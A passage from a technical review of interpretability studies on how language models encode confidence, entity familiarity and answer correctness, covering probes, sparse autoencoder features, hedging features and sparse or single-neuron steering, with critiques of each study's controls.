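The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they measured different things. Cohen and colleagues' probes predicted errors, which have different causes in different datasets. The directions in Llama-3.3-70B tracked how evenly the model divided its probability between options, which means much the same in every multiple-choice test. A model could have one general signal for uncertainty between answers and many specific signals that it is likely to be wrong. Training both kinds of probe on the same model and questions would test this.

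### The value axis

Confidence in an answer may also be part of a broader signal for whether things are going well. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for such a signal in Qwen3-8B. They created 300 conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. They took the first paragraph the assistant wrote after discovering the rule, averaged the activations separately before and after the point where the paragraph satisfies the rule, and subtracted the earlier average from the later one.

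With rules that the researchers had not used to build it, this direction separated the two parts of the paragraph with an AUROC above 0.95. That test can't rule out a simpler explanation, because the "after" tokens always come later in the paragraph. The results on other tasks are more informative:

- On competition maths problems, the projection just before the model judged its own answer separated confident from unconfident judgements with an AUROC above 0.75.
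- The projection dropped when the model backtracked with words such as "Wait".
- It was usually higher for correct code than for the same code with shuffled lines, but it distinguished correct code from subtly faulty code less well.

Steering had matching effects. A push towards high value made the model more likely to say its answer was correct. It also made the model less likely to say "yes" when asked whether its answer was *incorrect*, so the push didn't simply favour "yes". The model also backtracked less and wrote code with fewer comments. A push towards low value had the opposite effects.

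One experiment suggests that the axis is not specifically about correctness. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to choose a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from short lists. The preferred word then had the highest projection on the axis in 36% of trials, up from 21%. When 20 of these models had to use their preferred word in variable names, they wrote code with fewer comments, as if they were more confident, even though the word preference has no bearing on whether the code works.

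The axis is therefore more like the readiness to commit that Kumaran found behind stated confidence than like a correctness probe. Confidence in an answer could still be one of several influences on it. Comparing right and wrong answers for which the model states equal confidence would show whether the axis contains any information about correctness beyond that stated confidence.

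## Learned features and distributed sets of neurons

A correctness signal can occupy a few dimensions and still involve thousands of neurons. Some evidence falls between the single-neuron and population accounts. Researchers have found individual sparse autoencoder (SAE) features (learned directions active on few inputs) that affect whether a model refuses or hedges. Others have steered models with one unit or a few dozen units spread across many layers.

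### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that respond to whether a model knows anything about a person or thing. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each feature they calculated

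score = (share of unknown entities that activate it) − (share of known entities that activate it)

A feature that is active on 80% of unknown entities and 10% of known ones scores 0.7, the difference between the two shares. The researchers chose the feature whose lowest score across the four categories was highest, which ruled out features that worked for only one category, such as songs. They found a "known" feature the same way, with the two shares swapped. The best features were in the middle layers. The "unknown" feature is active on the misspelled name "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent film "20 Angry Men".

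The team then steered the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model on 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" direction raised refusals to almost 100% in every category, and it could also make the model refuse a question about a famous player. Adding the "known" direction slightly reduced refusals and led the model to invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

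These pushes were about twice as long as the activations they changed. If such a push is at right angles to the activation, the original activation is only 45% as long as the result, so the next normalisation shrinks everything else in the stream by more than half. Ferrando and colleagues used random features at the same strength as a control, but another of their experiments avoids the problem. They altered every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. The steering studies of expressed doubt did not include this kind of erasure. Erasing random directions in the same way would show how specific the effect is.

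The results fit the sparse-feature account fairly well. The autoencoder learned the direction without labels for known and unknown entities, although the researchers needed labels to pick it out afterwards. They did not trace which MLP neurons write to it.

The feature may also cause refusals indirectly. Some attention heads retrieve facts from the tokens of a name, and they attend less to unknown names than to known ones. Steering with the "unknown" feature reduced this attention even for known names. The model may therefore refuse partly because it has failed to retrieve the facts.

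A model can recognise a name and still answer a question about it wrongly. In a separate search, the team looked for features that predict errors in an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, just before it answers, excluding questions it refused. The best feature separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, this feature is active on reports that a fire's cause is still under investigation or that someone's medical condition is undisclosed, so it seems to respond to missing information in general.

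### A default refusal

Researchers at Anthropic traced a related pathway in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name unfamiliar to the model, it replied that it was sorry but could find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features promoted this response. Features that are active in any conversation with a user activate this group by default, and features for unfamiliar names increase its activity. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress the group, and the model answers "Basketball".

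Activating the known-answer features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport. Activating the unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan question did not make it refuse, whereas a single feature had been enough to make Gemma refuse a question about a famous player. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations, so the pathway is probably only part of the mechanism.

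In one naturally occurring error, the model was asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the known-entity features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar. Suppressing them strongly enough led to a refusal. These are case studies of a few prompts, but they suggest that recognizing a name can lead the model to answer a question even when it lacks the particular fact.

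### Twenty features for "might" and "could"

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* examines how Qwen3-4B expresses doubt in words, using short stories in which an object is in one of three boxes. The model can say that the object *is* in the third box if the story rules out the other two, but should say only that it *might* be there if the story rules out just one. On the stories that called for doubt, the model was wrongly certain 14% of the time when it answered in words, 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and 80% when it rated its certainty from 1 to 5.

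The researchers searched layers 20 to 29 for transcoder features, the counterpart of SAE features for MLP blocks. They ranked the features once by how much their activation differed between the two kinds of story, and once by how strongly they were estimated to push the next word towards "might" or "could" and away from "is" or "did". They averaged the two rankings and took the top 20 features for uncertainty.

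Scaling these features down on stories where the model had hedged correctly reduced its success rate from 99% to 69% at three-quarters strength, 39% at half, 16% at a quarter and zero when they were silenced. Scaling down random sets of features had no such effect, and silencing the top 20 features for certainty changed nothing. The paper concludes that certainty is a default carried by many shared features, and that a small dedicated set overrides it when the model hedges. This would support the population account for certainty and the sparse-feature account for doubt. But "is" may be the default simply because it is the most natural word after "The pencil".

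The researchers tripled the 20 features on the stories where the model had been wrongly certain:

| How the model expresses doubt | Wrongly certain answers | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Words such as "might" | 34 | 32 |
| "I don't know" | 82 | 30 |
| A rating below 5 | 241 | 1 |

The first row is partly explained by the researchers' choice of features that push the model towards "might" and "could". The second row is better evidence for a more general signal of doubt. The third suggests that the signal isn't general enough to affect ratings, although according to the paper, the model was already giving the top rating an average probability of 0.95. The lack of effect may also be because tripling a feature's activation does nothing if the activation is zero.

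The researchers boosted the features only where the model should have hedged, so a change that made it hedge about everything would have scored just as well. Tripling the features on stories that justify certainty would test whether the boost has that effect.

For a new task, the researchers fixed the features at between one and five times their level in the stories. They asked the model whether someone could do probable and improbable things, with 70 questions of each kind, and had another language model rate how certain the answers sounded. Many answers moved from "somewhat certain" to a less certain category. The shift grew with the strength of the intervention for improbable events but stayed small for probable ones, where the "very certain" answers did not change.

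The changes in wording varied. In a statement that someone "can" start a fire with kindling, "can" became "could". The model's description of chopping a carrot with a sword went from "certainly possible" to "unusual and impractical", and its answer to a question about eating soup from a bucket described the question as playful or hypothetical. The last two changes reflect the strangeness of the event more than doubt, so the features may respond to a broader idea of what is merely possible.

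The effect carried over only partly to other languages. Tripling the features raised accuracy on the uncertain stories from 43.9% to 57.2% in Italian and from 64.1% to 70.6% in Chinese. The gains amount to about a quarter of the failures in Italian and a fifth in Chinese, compared with nearly all of them in English.

### Single features and correctness

The evidence for sparse features is weaker when the signal is whether an answer is correct. Cho and colleagues, who found a correctness signal of two to eight dimensions, report that no single SAE feature explained even 6% of the variance in correctness, while linear probes explained more than 35%. If right and wrong answers are equally common and a feature's activations follow a normal distribution in each group, 6% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.64. By the same conversion, Ferrando and colleagues' error feature would explain about 16%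 of the variance.

This comparison is narrow because it used an autoencoder from the middle of GPT-2, whereas the correctness signal was clearest in that model's last layer. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) also reports that individual SAE features had negligible causal effects on correctness signals.

A few features together can do much better. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) used three features from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether the model would answer multiple-choice questions correctly, with an AUROC of 0.787. The entropy of the model's answer probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.805. When the model answered only if its chance of being right, as predicted from the three features, was at least 60%, it answered 53% of the questions and its accuracy rose from 62% to 81%.

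Patel and colleagues found these features by comparing three groups of answers. Features that were more active for uncertain correct answers than for confident correct ones counted as uncertainty features. Those that were more active for confident wrong answers than for confident correct ones counted as incorrectness features. They put features that met both conditions in a third group, called confounded, which includes the three predictive features.

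Suppressing one uncertainty feature in the last layer lowered Llama's accuracy by 10.2 percentage points, while suppressing incorrectness features changed accuracy by an average of only 0.03 points. The paper concludes that the model has features that reliably track its errors but don't affect its output.

That null result has simpler explanations. The researchers tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the incorrectness features may have passed by chance. A classifier that used these features did little better than guessing. Only 7.5% of the incorrectness features kept their label when the researchers split confident from uncertain answers at the median instead of comparing the extremes. Even features that do detect errors might have no effect on accuracy, because a model can detect a wrong answer without being able to produce the right one.

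Suppressing 55 confounded features together raised accuracy by 1.1 points and cut average entropy from 0.824 to 0.205, while suppressing random features changed almost nothing. The researchers had kept only features whose individual suppression lowered entropy without lowering accuracy. When they selected on entropy alone, suppressing the selected features lowered accuracy by 10.8 points, so the confounded group as a whole isn't harmful.

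An entropy of 0.205 corresponds to a probability of about 96% for one option with the rest split evenly, yet the model was right only 63% of the time. The intervention must have made the model very overconfident, so the lower entropy isn't an improvement here either.

### Steering with a few dozen units

None of these studies compared features with small sets of the model's own units. Two studies from 2026 steered models using such units, but neither tested confidence.

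Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, worked on simple tasks such as translating a word into French, naming a country's capital or picking the fruit from a list. A model usually works out the task from ten examples in the prompt and fails without them. The aim was to make it succeed without examples by changing as few units as possible. The paper calls these units neurons, but they are coordinates of the attention heads' outputs. The method has four steps:

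1. Measure how much each unit's average activation differs between prompts with ten examples and prompts with none.
2. Multiply this difference by an estimate of how strongly the unit affects the right answer, and keep the units with the largest results.
3. Repeatedly adjust which units to change and by how much, without exceeding a fixed number of units.
4. Add the resulting changes at the last token of new prompts that contain no examples.

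The third step is necessary because the units interact. In the French task, some units that were estimated to help a lot made the right answer less likely, and the best strength for changing one unit depended on how strongly the researchers changed another.

The team compared the method with function vectors, a dense steering method that averages the outputs of selected attention heads and adds the result to the residual stream. The table gives accuracy in percent, first for tasks where the model must supply the answer and then for tasks where the answer is in the prompt.

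| Intervention | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 / 28 | 4 / 3 |
| Function vector in its best layer | 57 / 63 | 33 / 43 |
| 64 units, without step 3 | 66 / 73 | 53 / 65 |
| 64 units, all steps | 89 / 98 | 87 / 98 |
| As many units as the residual stream has coordinates | 90 / 99 | 89 / 99 |

Sixty-four units are fewer than 0.1% of the total, and on many tasks 4 to 32 were enough. Small sets worked much better when their units came from several layers instead of one, but with 64 or more units, a single layer could be enough.

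The comparison doesn't show that sparse steering is better than dense steering in general. The sparse method searches directly for changes that produce the right answer, while a function vector is just an average. A fairer comparison would use a dense vector trained for the same goal.

In a second test, Ernst and colleagues steered Gemma 2 models to work particular concepts into open-ended answers. Their method performed about as well as recent dense methods when it changed as many units as the residual stream has coordinates, and also when it changed 1,024. When it changed 64, it only matched simpler dense baselines. The number of units needed therefore depends on the behaviour, and confidence could resemble either the simple tasks or concept steering.

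The selected sets also contained units with no special connection to the concept. The researchers chose 256 units for each of 150 concepts in the 9-billion-parameter model, and 81 units appeared in more than 80% of the sets. These units presumably help with steering in general. A similar search for confidence units would need to compare the selected units with those selected for unrelated behaviours.

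### Steering with one neuron

In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) used a single MLP neuron to make a fictional texting partner more distant. They wrote a guarded reply and an eager reply to each of eight messages, then ranked the neurons in Qwen3.5-4B by how much their contributions differed between the two kinds of reply. After trying several candidates and steering strengths, they chose neuron 7515 in layer 9.

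To compare neurons fairly, they chose the change in activation so that

length of the added vector = dose × typical length of the residual stream in that layer

A dose of 0.3 therefore adds a vector 30% as long as a typical activation, whatever the size of the neuron's output weights. Three language models rated how distant the replies to new messages were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average ratings were 1.1 to 1.2 without steering. At a dose of 0.3, the averages were 1.2 to 2.0 for three random neurons from the same layer and 2.6 to 3.0 for the chosen neuron.

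The researchers could also change the direction of the effect during a conversation. When they alternated between positive and negative doses, raters judged that the replies moved as planned in 18 to 21 of 24 switches, compared with 7 to 9 for a random neuron. However, replies became somewhat less coherent, and the character sometimes avoided answering an arithmetic question. A person who compared replies without knowing their source often saw no difference, but when they did, they tended to favour the expected direction.

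The random neurons are a useful but lenient control for general disruption. Chawla and Dhiman picked their neuron from many candidates and compared it with three chosen at random. The best of many arbitrary directions should beat a few random ones even if the model has no neuron for social distance. They also tried four published single-neuron recipes for related traits, and none produced the intended style. They did not compare their neuron with a dense steering vector, so the study doesn't show whether one neuron works as well.

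Steering one neuron in this way amounts to dense steering along the direction of its output weights. The model has 32 layers with 9,216 neurons each, so there are 294,912 such directions. If these were random vectors in 2,560 dimensions, the closest match to any given target direction would have a cosine of about 0.09, nearly five times the typical size of 0.02. A careful search can therefore find a neuron that steers much better than average even if the model uses none of its neurons for that purpose.

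### Enough to steer is not the same as normally used

Suppose a model normally represents something by raising 1,000 units by 0.1 each, for a total increase of 100, and later layers respond when the total increase is at least 50. Raising just ten of those units by 10 each also gives 100, so steering with them produces the same response. But if a researcher holds those ten units at their baseline values during normal processing, the total increase only falls to 99, and the later layers still respond. The ten units are therefore sufficient to cause the behaviour, but the model doesn't need them to produce it.

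The sparse interventions could work in this way. Ernst and colleagues begin with units that change when the prompt contains examples, which is some evidence that the units are involved. They then search for strengths that produce the right answer, whether or not the model reaches those values by itself. A test of normal use would keep the ten examples in the prompt but fix the 64 units at their average values from prompts without examples. If the model still translated correctly, it wouldn't need those units to change. For the neuron that affects social distance, the equivalent test is to fix its activation at the average and see whether guarded and eager characters still sound different.

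Different interventions can also act through the same later steps. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) reports that steering vectors for refusal worked through similar circuits regardless of how researchers obtained them, and that about 10% of the model's connections were enough to reproduce the effect. Successful steering may therefore reveal more about which parts of the model respond to a signal than about which parts normally produce it. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* extends this warning to any method that judges claims about a model's representations only by the model's output.

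Removing units or directions during normal operation provides better evidence. Erasing Gemma's "unknown" direction reduced its refusals, and silencing 20 features in Qwen3-4B stopped it from hedging, but silencing H-Neurons hardly changed how often models answered correctly. The strongest evidence for a small dedicated code therefore comes from learned features and concerns refusal and wording.
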